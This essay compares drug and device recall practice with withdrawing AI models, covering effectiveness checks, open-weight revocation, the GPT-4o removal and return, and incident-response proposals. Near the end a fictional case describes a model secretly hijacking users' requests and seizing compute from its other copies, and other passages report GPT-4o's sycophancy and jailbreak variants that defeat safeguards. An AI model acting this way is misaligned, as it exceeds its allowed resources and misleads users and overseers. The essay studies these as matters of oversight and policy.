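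There are reasons to keep the threshold high. Few people want a cabinet secretary to supervise a chatbot's tone, and a power to impose small restrictions would be easy to use against a company that has fallen out with the White House. Ordinary law also applies below the threshold. In the week of Newsom's announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But lawsuits take years, and they do not settle what a developer must do in the meantime about a model that is still running. If officials can act quickly only by declaring an imminent catastrophe, they will be tempted to describe lesser hazards as catastrophes or to ignore them.

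## Reaching every copy and checking that the fix worked

A corrective action protects people only if it reaches the product they are using. For a drug or device, someone must find out which hospitals, shops and patients have the affected units, tell them what to do, and check that they did it. AI developers can skip much of this work for hosted models, but it may be impossible for open-weight ones. Makers of drugs, devices and models also need to know whether the repaired product still has the fault.

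### The recall strategy

The plan for a US recall is called a "recall strategy". The firm writes it if the firm initiates the recall, and the FDA writes it if the agency requests the recall. The strategy must take into account the health hazard evaluation, how easily people can identify the product, how obvious the fault is to them, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products will stay available. Under the FDA's regulation, a firm need not wait for the agency to review its strategy before starting the recall.

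The strategy sets the recall's depth, or how far down the distribution chain it goes. Depending on the hazard and how widely the product was distributed, a recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to retailers, or reach consumers and users.

The strategy also states whether the public needs a warning. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent situations in which other ways of preventing use of the product seem inadequate. It usually issues the warning after consulting the firm, through the general news media or channels aimed at groups such as doctors and hospitals.

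Finally, the strategy sets the level of effectiveness checks, in which the firm visits, calls or writes to consignees (anyone who received, bought or used the product) to verify that they got the notice and acted on it. The table applies the five levels to a device sent to 2,000 hospitals.

| Level | Share of consignees contacted | Hospitals contacted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2,000 |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, decided case by case | 201 to 1,999 |
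| C | 10% | 200 |
| D | 2% | 40 |
| E | None | 0 |

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 hospitals never saw the notice, perhaps because it went to a purchasing manager who had left. A Level D check of 40 randomly chosen hospitals would find two of the 100 on average, with about a 13% chance of finding none. A Level C check would find about 10. The firm could then estimate that its notice had missed roughly one hospital in 20, but the other 90 would still be using the device unless the firm extended its checks.

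The FDA recommends Level A for Class I recalls, according to a 2011 GAO review. Because the FDA often assigns the class weeks after a recall begins, a firm that expected Class II may have to contact more customers and send a revised notice. Device makers told GAO that customers can mistake the revised notice for a new recall.

The FDA also audits some recalls, mostly in Classes I and II, by contacting a sample of consignees itself. If the repair comes later than the notice, as with new software or a technician's visit, the FDA's procedures manual suggests splitting the audit, with some checks to establish that consignees know about the problem and later ones to confirm that the firm has made the repair.

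### Lot numbers and device identifiers

A recall notice has to identify the affected units. Manufacturers usually mark each production batch with a lot number, and may give each unit of a more complex device its own serial number. A firm that cannot tell its lots apart may have to recall all of them. The FDA advises firms to code their products well enough to identify every lot, and to keep distribution records for longer than the product's shelf life and expected use.

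Most devices sold in the United States also carry a unique device identifier. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other can include the lot, serial number and expiry date. If a hospital records the identifier when it implants a device, it can later search its records for patients who have a recalled device. The FDA's labelling rules require downloaded medical software to display its identifier at start-up or through a menu command, with the version number in place of a lot number. General chatbots have no such requirement, and a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

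Even with good codes, a firm needs to know where its products went. A manufacturer usually knows its direct customers and relies on them to pass the notice on, which the FDA calls a sub-recall. A shop where people pay cash may have no customer list, and a distributor may keep its list confidential. In these cases, the FDA may contact people itself or ask state agencies for help.

A sub-recall is enough only if the customer passed the product on unchanged. If the customer used it as a component, or repackaged or relabelled it in a way that hid the original name or lot code, the result is a new product under the FDA's manual and may need its own recall. AI developers face both problems when other companies modify or resell their models.

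### How often recalls reach every device

GAO examined 53 Class I device recalls that began between 2005 and 2009. Forty were complete or terminated by the time of its review. In 19 of those, the firm had corrected or removed every device, and in the other 21 it had not. Firms could not find some customers, and some customers no longer knew where the device was. Owners of an unapproved magnetic device for back pain and arthritis refused to send it back.

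A low return rate does not necessarily mean that people are still in danger. One firm distributed 1,400 tracheal tubes in medical kits for children and got back only 200, but it said that doctors had probably used the rest. A recall of glucose test strips was harder to judge because shops had sold the strips to people who may never have heard about the recall.

The FDA's audits did not always show whether a recall had worked. The agency told its investigators to contact only 2% to 10% of those affected, and in 17 of the 45 audited recalls they completed fewer checks than assigned. They also disagreed about what counted as effective. In the recall of an implantable pump, 14 of the 68 checks found doctors who had not received the notice or did not remember it, and the investigators recorded eight of those checks as ineffective and six as effective.

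The FDA used to have no benchmark for how many devices a firm should recover, and manufacturers told GAO that the agency was generally satisfied after three attempts to contact customers. According to GAO's *Medical Devices*, the FDA has since set thresholds, which vary by recall class, for the proportion of devices that firms should correct or remove. It also considers how long the device had been on the market and whether it was a consumable.

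### When a recall ends

The FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the firm has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the product has been removed or corrected. A recall can therefore end with some units still missing. Officials look at audit results, disposal records and the firm's status reports, which normally arrive every two to four weeks. The reports state how many consignees the firm has notified, how many have replied, and how many products each has returned or corrected.

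The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO found in 2011 that the agency had missed this target about half the time, and in 2025 that it had missed it for 74% of recalls. GAO also found that Class I recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years, from start to termination. That average is probably too low, because it covers only the 98 of the 350 recalls that the FDA had terminated, and the slowest were still open.

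Some of this delay is paperwork, and an open recall can wrongly suggest that a repaired device is still dangerous. But FDA officials also told GAO that they often do not review status reports or make audit visits because they lack staff. They can miss problems as a result, as a case in the earlier review shows. A manufacturer of portable defibrillators asked the FDA to terminate a recall in February 2006, but the agency did not begin its assessment until May 2010. The firm then said that 91 users had never confirmed a required upgrade and that it could not locate another 13 devices.

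### The Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and users might inhale or swallow the pieces or breathe in chemicals. According to the FDA, the recall covered 15 million devices worldwide, many of them in people's bedrooms.

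In November 2021 the FDA held a call with Philips about what it called "ineffective recall audit checks", according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Orders Philips To Bolster Communications Around Recalled Breathing Machines*. On March 10, 2022, the agency ordered Philips to properly notify users, suppliers and health professionals. The FDA said in a bulletin that a significant portion of users were probably unaware of the risk.

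A day later Philips (2022) said that it had reached the "vast majority" of devices in use in the United States and that owners had registered about 2.6 million of them. The FDA estimated that only half of the people with recalled devices had registered, according to Drugwatch's *FDA* (2022). Both statements could be accurate if Philips sent notices to most owners and only half responded. Registration was the more useful measure, since an owner who had not registered was not in line for a replacement.

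Later figures also need careful reading. Until April 2023, Philips' website gave a total of 2,460,000 "new replacement devices and repair kits". The FDA pointed out that this included kits sent to Philips' own repair centres, and that considerably fewer devices had been shipped to patients. Philips' *Information for business customers* claims that the company has dealt with 99% of "actionable" registrations for sleep therapy devices worldwide. A registration is actionable only if it contains the necessary information and is not waiting for the patient or supplier to act, so the figure leaves out the people who were hardest to reach.

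Some repaired machines had new faults. In certain ventilators, the replacement foam could come away from its backing and block the air inlet. Philips also gave some repaired sleep apnoea machines incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, which could make a machine deliver treatment under the wrong prescription or deliver no treatment. The company had expected to finish the repairs and replacements in about 12 months. Almost three years after the recall began, a federal court ordered it to carry out a remediation plan agreed with the FDA.

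### Who an AI developer can reach

The developer of a chat app can do much better than Philips, but it can reach fewer copies as other companies and users take more control of the model.

| How people get the model | Whom the developer can find and notify | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Every account holder, but not people who use it without an account | Any version, for everyone |
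| Programming interface with snapshots | The customer, but not the customer's users | Any snapshot |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company, and its customers if it shares the list | The model, directly or through the cloud company |
| Products built on a hosted model | The company that made the product | The model behind the product |
| Fine-tuned or distilled descendants | Customers who tuned the model on the developer's servers | Only descendants on those servers |
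| Open weights | Hosting platforms and some registered downloaders | Its own hosted copies and download pages |

A developer can normally tell from its logs who used a faulty version in its own app, so it could notify each of them at little cost. This would be equivalent to a user-level recall with Level A checks.

If a customer uses a faulty snapshot through the developer's API, the developer can email the customer and then monitor its requests to that snapshot. This is a more complete effectiveness check than a device maker can usually carry out. If the requests continue, the developer can shut the snapshot down. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models. Their customer lists may be confidential, like a medical distributor's, so the developer may have to rely on the cloud company to pass on the notice.

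Products built on a model create a chain of customers. If a faulty model powers a tutoring app, the model's developer can shut off the model but usually cannot contact the students, who may not know which model they were using. Shutting off a model also doesn't correct what it has already produced. If a coding model inserted a security flaw into a customer's software, the flaw would remain. In the FDA's terms, the customer has used a faulty component to make a new product, and somebody would have to find and repair that product separately.

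A repair to the original model does not automatically repair versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples. A developer that does the tuning on its own servers can list every version and disable the affected ones, but the customer may have to repeat the tuning on the corrected model. A distilled model may inherit the fault through the original model's answers without containing any of the original's weights, and the developer has no technical means of stopping it.

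Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few companies that fine-tune models come close to that threshold. The FDA's test is much stricter, since repackaging a product can make it new. The Commission's threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but it also leaves many altered copies without anyone who must correct them under the rules for general-purpose models.

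### Removed releases that live on

LAION-5B, a dataset from a German non-profit organisation, contained more than five billion links to web images, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included more than 3,000 suspected links to child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset down. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links it had matched to lists from child protection groups, and said people with old copies could compare the two and delete the difference. The correction was sensible, but it depended on those people knowing about it and choosing to act.

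Models already trained on the dataset were a harder problem. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, if they had no added safety measures. Runway, the company that had published the main copy on Hugging Face, deleted it in August 2024 without publicly giving a safety reason. Another account soon offered the same files. Software that loaded the model from its old address stopped working until someone changed the address, so the deletion mostly affected people who had not saved a copy.

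Google's removal of Gemma was deliberately narrower. Gemma is a family of open-weight models that people could also try in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Google took Gemma off AI Studio but kept it available to developers through its API, and the weights remained public. Google said that non-developers had been using AI Studio to ask Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended.

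If the hazard was that ordinary people mistook an experimental model for a reference work, removing it from the website where they did so was a reasonable depth of recall. But the model could still invent allegations, and anyone could put it in a product for ordinary people. Deleting Google's download pages would not have prevented that, because others already had copies, though it would have made new ones a little harder to get.

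### Tracing a model's descendants

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site uses this information to display a family tree. This is the nearest thing open models have to distribution records, but it relies on uploaders being honest and covers only models on the platform.

Researchers have developed ways to check such claims. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) compares models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so close relatives have similar weights. To work out which model came first, the method uses a statistical property of the weights that tends to shift in a consistent direction during training. It needs the weights of both models, so it cannot identify a model that is available only through a company's website.

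Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used only the models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. They gave both models the same prompts and counted how often the two chose the same next word or word fragment. If the suspected descendant agreed with the original significantly more often than unrelated models did, they concluded that it was derived from the original. In tests covering more than 600 models, at least 90% of the models they identified as descendants really were, and they found 80% to 90% of all the descendants.

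This would help an investigator who already suspects a product, but a regulator would still need to know which services to test, and copies on private computers would remain hidden. Distilled models are harder still to trace, because they need not share any weights with the original. A developer can put a statistical watermark in its model's text, and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training on such text can leave detectable traces in the new model. The developer must have added the watermark before anyone copied the text.

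### Whether published weights can be revoked

A licence can give the developer a legal right to end someone's use. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, after which the user must delete the model. This does not help if the model is faulty but the user has kept to the terms. Other developers use Apache 2.0, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence. Google's 2025 terms for Gemma reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but downloaded weights have no built-in connection through which Google could do this.

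A developer could publish only encrypted weights that run on special hardware after checking a licence online. It could then disable a faulty model by refusing the next check. But users could no longer freely inspect or alter the model, or run it wherever they liked, which is the reason for publishing weights. Anyone who extracted an unencrypted copy could also share it permanently.

Other researchers have tried to make dangerous abilities hard to restore, so that revocation would matter less. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attackers' fine-tuning during training and adjusted the model to resist it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat this defence and a similar one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI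 and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports better results from removing text about biological threats before training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Developers have to take all these precautions before release, and none of them fixes a fault discovered later.

### Checking that a behaviour has gone

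Even a recall that recovers every unit can fail if the repair does not work. In 2005 a firm recalled a spinal implant because its screws were coming loose after surgery. It removed all the devices, changed the design and put the implant back on sale in April 2006. Between December 2006 and March 2007, the FDA received five reports of patients who needed further surgery. It found in September 2007 that the correction was inadequate, and the firm began a second recall in May 2009. A hosted model carries the same kind of risk, because a repair can reach every user within a day and still not work.

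The simplest check is to repeat the conversations in which the fault appeared. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves little. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests). If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in spring 2025 had one conversation a week, that rate would allow 500,000 failures a week. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

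Developers can also sample live conversations, which include requests that no tester thought of. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows the fault, and an automatic checker examines a million conversations. If the checker catches 90% of the 100 faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 10,090, of which only 90 are faulty. A perfect repair would reduce the total to about 10,000. That difference is smaller than the expected chance variation between two samples, so the developer could not tell whether the repair had worked unless people read the flagged conversations. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer does not keep their messages, so later samples leave out their conversations.

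Jailbreak fixes are harder to check because attackers change their methods in response. A filter may block a harmful request in English but miss it in translation or when a user spreads it over several messages. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repaired Fable 5 safeguards covered only the reported technique. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

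To check that a jailbreak fix works, the developer should test it against new variants, preferably from testers who did not help design the fix, and report how many it blocks separately from the result on the original technique. The developer should repeat the tests after later updates, because further training can weaken a safeguard that worked before. Deciding how many variants are enough takes judgement, as does the FDA's decision that a firm has made "all reasonable efforts", but an attacker may find another variant after the developer has closed the case.

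## The harm done by removal, and how withdrawn products return

A recall can harm people who relied on the product, even if it recovers every unit. Patients who lose a drug may go untreated, and removing an implant requires another operation. Users of an AI model may lose a tool they work with or something they regarded as a friend. Some withdrawn products have therefore returned, usually with limits on who may use them.

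### Patients after the valsartan recall

In July 2018 manufacturers recalled several generic versions of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, because some batches contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The FDA estimated in its *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from contaminated batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes. It called this a worst case and said stopping the drug was far riskier than taking it. The agency told patients to keep taking recalled tablets until a pharmacist or doctor had replaced them.

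Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues studied how patients in Ontario fared after the valsartan recall. They used four provincewide health databases to compare monthly emergency visits and hospital admissions in the 18 months before the recall with those in the six months after it (The Hospitalist, 2019). The 55,461 patients were all 65 or older and had received at least one recalled product (American College of Cardiology, *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall*, 2019).

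Within a month of the valsartan recall, 74% of patients had switched to another drug of the same class and 9% to a version of valsartan that was not under recall, according to Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019). But three months after the recall, 10.7% had not filled a prescription for any alternative. Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11% of patients a month to 0.17%, then declined, and hospital admissions for high blood pressure did not change. Emergency visits and admissions for strokes and transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes") rose gradually, by 6% and 8%.

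The 55% rise in emergency visits reported in headlines amounts to about 33 extra visits in a month among 55,461 patients. By the FDA's worst-case estimate, the same number of people taking the highest contaminated dose for four years would have about seven extra cancers over their lifetimes. An emergency visit is much less serious than cancer, and Jackevicius and colleagues could not tell whether patients came for uncontrolled blood pressure or for a new prescription. Still, when the original hazard is this small, even modest harm from the recall matters.

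A US study found less disruption. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared 13.8 million users of valsartan and two related drugs that firms recalled later with 23.4 million users of similar drugs. Switching rose by 8.5 percentage points in the first three months, and average adherence hardly changed over 18 months. But 72% of the first group took losartan, which firms did not begin recalling until that autumn. The study also stopped counting patients once their last prescription ran out, so someone who gave up treatment for good would drop out of the average without lowering it. It is therefore poorly suited to finding people like Ontario's 10.7%.

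*Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* found no sign of under-treatment, because prescriptions for a related drug rose as those for valsartan fell, but national totals could miss individual patients who stopped treatment. *Retrospective cohort study 2018 angiotensin receptor blocker recalls* followed 76,934 US valsartan users for six months and found that their hazard of cardiac events was 1.22 times that of patients on similar drugs that had not been recalled. The study counted urgent care visits for high blood pressure as cardiac events, so some of the excess may come from people seeking prescriptions. Some harm from the recall seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

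Part of the harm was avoidable. Jackevicius pointed out that regulators notify doctors, who do not know which of their patients have recalled tablets, whereas pharmacists have the lot numbers and could replace the drug themselves. The FDA admitted that prescription bottles do not always show lot numbers, so some patients probably returned medicine that had not been recalled.

### Recalled heart leads that stay in place

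Removing a recalled implant can be more dangerous than leaving it in place. In 2007, Medtronic recalled the Sprint Fidelis lead, a thin wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, because its conductors fractured too often, according to *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study*. A fractured lead can cause the defibrillator to give painful, unnecessary shocks or prevent it from giving a lifesaving one. To remove the lead, a surgeon has to free it from the scar tissue that holds it to the vein and heart wall.

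Reported risks of that operation vary. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* describes two groups of Fidelis patients. In one, 8.1% had major complications and one patient died. In the other, one patient died among 308 extractions. *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in congenital heart disease* cites 143 extractions of various leads, with major complications in 4.3% and no deaths. In *Extraction outcomes of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator leads vary by manufacturer and model family*, surgeons completely removed 98.7% of 150 Fidelis leads, and major complications were no more common than with other makes.

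These figures come from patients whom doctors chose to operate on. The doctors who reported the 8.1% figure extracted 248 Fidelis leads, abandoned 51 after a simple pull failed, and left 169 alone. They did not discuss their reasons, so other patients might face a higher or lower risk.

For a rough comparison, suppose that 1,000 patients have working Fidelis leads, that 3% of the leads fail each year, and that one failure in ten causes serious harm. The assumed 3% is plausible because, in the study of congenital heart disease that reported the 143 extractions, other leads failed at 2.3% a year and Fidelis leads were associated with more failures. The one in ten is only illustrative. The table uses the 4.3% complication rate and covers five years.

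| Per 1,000 patients over five years | Remove every lead now | Remove only leads that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 141 |
| Major complications of surgery | 43 | 6 |
| Serious harm from failed leads | 0 | 14 |
| Total harmed | 43 | 20 |

On these assumptions, removing every lead harms about twice as many people as waiting. Removal would be better only if more than about a quarter of failures caused serious harm. The calculation leaves out the risk that replacement leads also fail, which favours waiting, and the greater difficulty of extracting leads that have been in the body for longer, which favours acting early. A young patient may therefore decide differently from an 80-year-old with the same lead.

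Doctors often leave a recalled lead in place and monitor it if it still works. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a 2023 consensus statement that patients with recalled but functioning leads need closer follow-up. Monitoring patients counts as a correction under US device law, so a firm can carry out a recall while the product stays inside the patient.

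### How shortages enter the decision

US rules on recall strategies and mandatory device recalls take into account that patients cannot do without some products. The U.S. Code separately addresses shortages of important drugs, such as those that sustain life. If an enforcement action or warning letter could reasonably cause or worsen such a shortage, the health secretary must weigh the shortage's risk to patients against the risk of the violation, unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious harm to health.

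The duty covers enforcement and warning letters, but not recalls that firms start themselves, which are nearly all recalls. Courts cannot review how the secretary did the weighing, and a firm cannot use a shortage as a legal defence. The duty lapsed between July 2017 and December 2022, so it was not in force when firms recalled valsartan. The FDA did much the same weighing without it, setting temporary limits for the impurities in valsartan and related drugs and supporting recalls of products above those limits, with some exceptions.

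The exception for imminent danger is understandable because officials should not have to finish a shortage analysis while a contaminated drug is killing people. But if the drug is the only treatment for a fatal disease, removing it could also kill people quickly. Even then, the law allows the secretary to consider the shortage but does not require it.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In medical terms, this was closest to a market withdrawal. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

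In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by describing it as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. In the second group, a creative professional said losing GPT-4o without notice was "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese, including one from a user who cried all morning.

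The posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but this larger sample has the same bias because it also came from the hashtag. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Neither study tracked whether users recovered, moved to another model or came to harm. This evidence is weaker than Ontario's, where researchers could count everyone who had received a recalled product.

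The meaning of the protest is also disputed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief at losing an attachment, not as a rational judgement that the new model was worse, and reports that no published study had tested users' claims about the models. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness may lead its users to oppose its retirement. Emotional attachment does not explain the 13% of posts about work, because someone who has spent months learning to prompt one model has a practical reason to object when it disappears.

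OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. But free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure shows that most users had switched to other models, but it doesn't measure how hard the change was for the rest.

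### When the older model has its own risks

Restoring GPT-4o also brought back its faults. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, according to Wu, and its own tests had found GPT-4o considerably more sycophantic. The people most upset by the removal may have included those most exposed to these faults. Any return to an older version carries this risk, because the new version may have fixed some problems while introducing others. The April 2025 rollback was easier to justify because OpenAI was undoing a flaw that the new version had made worse.

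In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could move some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. A GPT-4o user who began to talk about a crisis might get an answer from GPT-5. This resembles a restriction on a drug's use, since GPT-4o remained available except in the conversations where OpenAI thought it riskiest. Some users objected because they had chosen GPT-4o for these conversations.

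### Business customers

A business that builds software on a model tests its instructions and checks against that model's behaviour, so a new version can break them even if it is better overall. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same 50 easy programming problems to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A customer could remove the marks with a line of code, but would first have to find out why the product had stopped working.

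Snapshots are the usual protection. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available to developers through its API. But it did not offer a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT had been using, and it removed the API's rolling copy of that version on February 17, 2026. According to Wu, the newest fixed snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI also lets organisations that rely on older models keep some of them for a limited period while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

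There is little published evidence on how often such changes cause failures in businesses, or how serious the failures are. Companies have reasons not to publicise them, so the lack of reports should not be taken as proof that changing a model is harmless, particularly where the software does something important, such as sorting messages from patients.

### Alosetron's return

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, was the first drug the FDA allowed back on the market after a withdrawal for safety reasons, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). The agency had approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. By that November, the FDA had received reports of at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the bowel, and 21 cases of serious complications of constipation. Some patients had died.

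The FDA had offered Glaxo Wellcome, the manufacturer of alosetron, a programme of restricted distribution, partly because, it said, the illness can be debilitating for some women. The company chose to withdraw the drug instead. *Bowel drug to go back on market* recounts that patients then wrote letters, telephoned and testified in public. The company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, reopened talks and applied in December 2001 to bring the drug back. An FDA advisory committee recommended restricted access the following April, and the agency approved the return in June 2002.

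By March 2002 the FDA had reports of 84 cases of colitis and 113 of serious constipation, with four deaths in total. That was nearly three times as many serious cases as it had known of when Lotronex was withdrawn, but it allowed the drug back for a narrower group of patients. The new approval covered only women with severe symptoms that had generally lasted at least six months, and whose doctors had ruled out other bowel disease, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. Doctors and patients also had to go through a programme that explained the risks. These women stood to benefit more than someone with mild symptoms, though their risk of bowel damage might be just as high.

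Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had petitioned for the drug's removal in 2000, opposed its return. It argued that the earlier trials had not shown the new recommended dose of 1 milligram a day to be significantly better than a placebo, and had shown more side effects at that dose. The objection is serious because halving a dose to make a drug safer does not help patients if it also removes the benefit. The group could raise it because it had access to the trial results.

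### Natalizumab's return

The FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for relapsing multiple sclerosis in November 2004. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after patients in trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Investigators eventually confirmed three cases, two of them fatal.

During the suspension, doctors looked for PML among more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no further confirmed cases. This put the risk at about one in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment, with wide uncertainty. Natalizumab had cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo, a larger reduction than older drugs had achieved in their own trials. At an advisory meeting in March 2006, patients told the FDA they would accept the risk.

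Natalizumab returned that summer, mainly for patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them. Doctors could not prescribe it alongside other drugs that affect the immune system, because the three patients had received such drugs. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol in a programme that also served as a registry. Nurses checked for warning signs before each monthly infusion, and prescribers reported on their patients at three months, six months and every six months after that.

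Some of the reasoning behind the restrictions later proved incomplete. In 2008 two patients who had taken natalizumab without the other drugs developed PML. Doctors and the makers were watching for the infection, so they recognised it, and regulators updated the warnings. Since 2012 a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML has helped doctors identify patients at higher risk. A conditional return therefore works best when the regulator treats the conditions as provisional and keeps collecting evidence on whether they are right.

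### How developers bring models back

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and has attributed the decision to feedback from paying users, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It cited no new safety test. People had used the model for over a year, so a few more months may not have required much testing. But OpenAI already had evidence that GPT-4o performed worse on sycophancy and emotional reliance, and access depended on a subscription rather than on a user's vulnerability or need.

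Fable 5 came back with more evidence, but still not enough for an outsider to check, because neither Anthropic nor the government published its tests in full. In the alosetron case, by contrast, Public Citizen could use the company's own trials to dispute the dose.

A developer may have good reason to keep the details of a jailbreak private, but there is hardly any reason for secrecy about a personality problem like sycophancy, because the test questions do not help an attacker.

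### Judging both harms for the people affected

For alosetron and natalizumab, regulators compared the danger of the drug with the danger of the untreated illness in the same patients, and the result changed when they considered a narrower group. In 2025, the FDA similarly distinguished between Elevidys patients who could walk and those who could not. An average across all users would have hidden these differences.

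This method is harder to apply to chatbots because dependence can itself be a harm. When a woman with severe bowel disease begs for alosetron, her plea is evidence of how much she needs it. A GPT-4o user's plea for the model may also be evidence of need, or of an unhealthy attachment that the model encouraged, or both. Protest alone is not enough to tell. Even if the attachment is unhealthy, sudden removal may be the worst way to end it. Doctors taper some addictive drugs instead of stopping them overnight for a similar reason.

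Developers of hosted models could measure the harm of removal more directly than drug regulators can. A developer could first retire a model for a randomly chosen tenth of its users and compare them with the rest for a month. It could ask both groups about their work and wellbeing, and see how many people left or moved to a riskier product. OpenAI could have run such a comparison in the six months between restoring GPT-4o and retiring it. Its retirement notice gave only one figure about GPT-4o's remaining users, which was how many still chose the model.

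## What a graduated corrective-action scheme for AI would require

Several authors have proposed parts of a recall system for AI, and some developers have written down what they would do if a model proved too dangerous. A full scheme would tie each grade of hazard to a measure and a deadline, which none of these proposals does. It would also need a working fallback, someone with the authority to decide, and a way to close a case.

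### Published proposals

O'Brien and colleagues, who compiled the list of 20 measures ranging from blocking a user to shutdown, also described a four-stage process for using them. In the preparation stage, the developer works out which dangers to expect, sets thresholds for action and decides who may act. In the monitoring stage, it tests the live model repeatedly, runs automatic checks on requests and answers, and collects reports from users and the press. In the execution stage, staff confirm that an alert is real, judge its severity, tell the government and restrict the model. In the recovery stage, the developer makes repairs, decides whether to restore service and reviews what went wrong.

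One of their fictional cases starts at one in the morning, when about 15% of requests start getting replies unrelated to the question. Complaints pass a preset limit of 3%, and the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. The company later finds that the model itself was hijacking the requests, taking computing power from its other copies to work on a task. It keeps the model off and tests earlier models for the same behaviour before bringing them back.

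The plan works because the company chose the limit, the exempt customers and the team leader's powers in advance. But O'Brien and colleagues leave the thresholds to developers and industry standards, do not recommend how to divide authority, and list as an open question the conditions for bringing a model back. Developers had promised little of this at the time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that the voluntary commitments of July 2023 left gaps in monitoring after release and in incident response.

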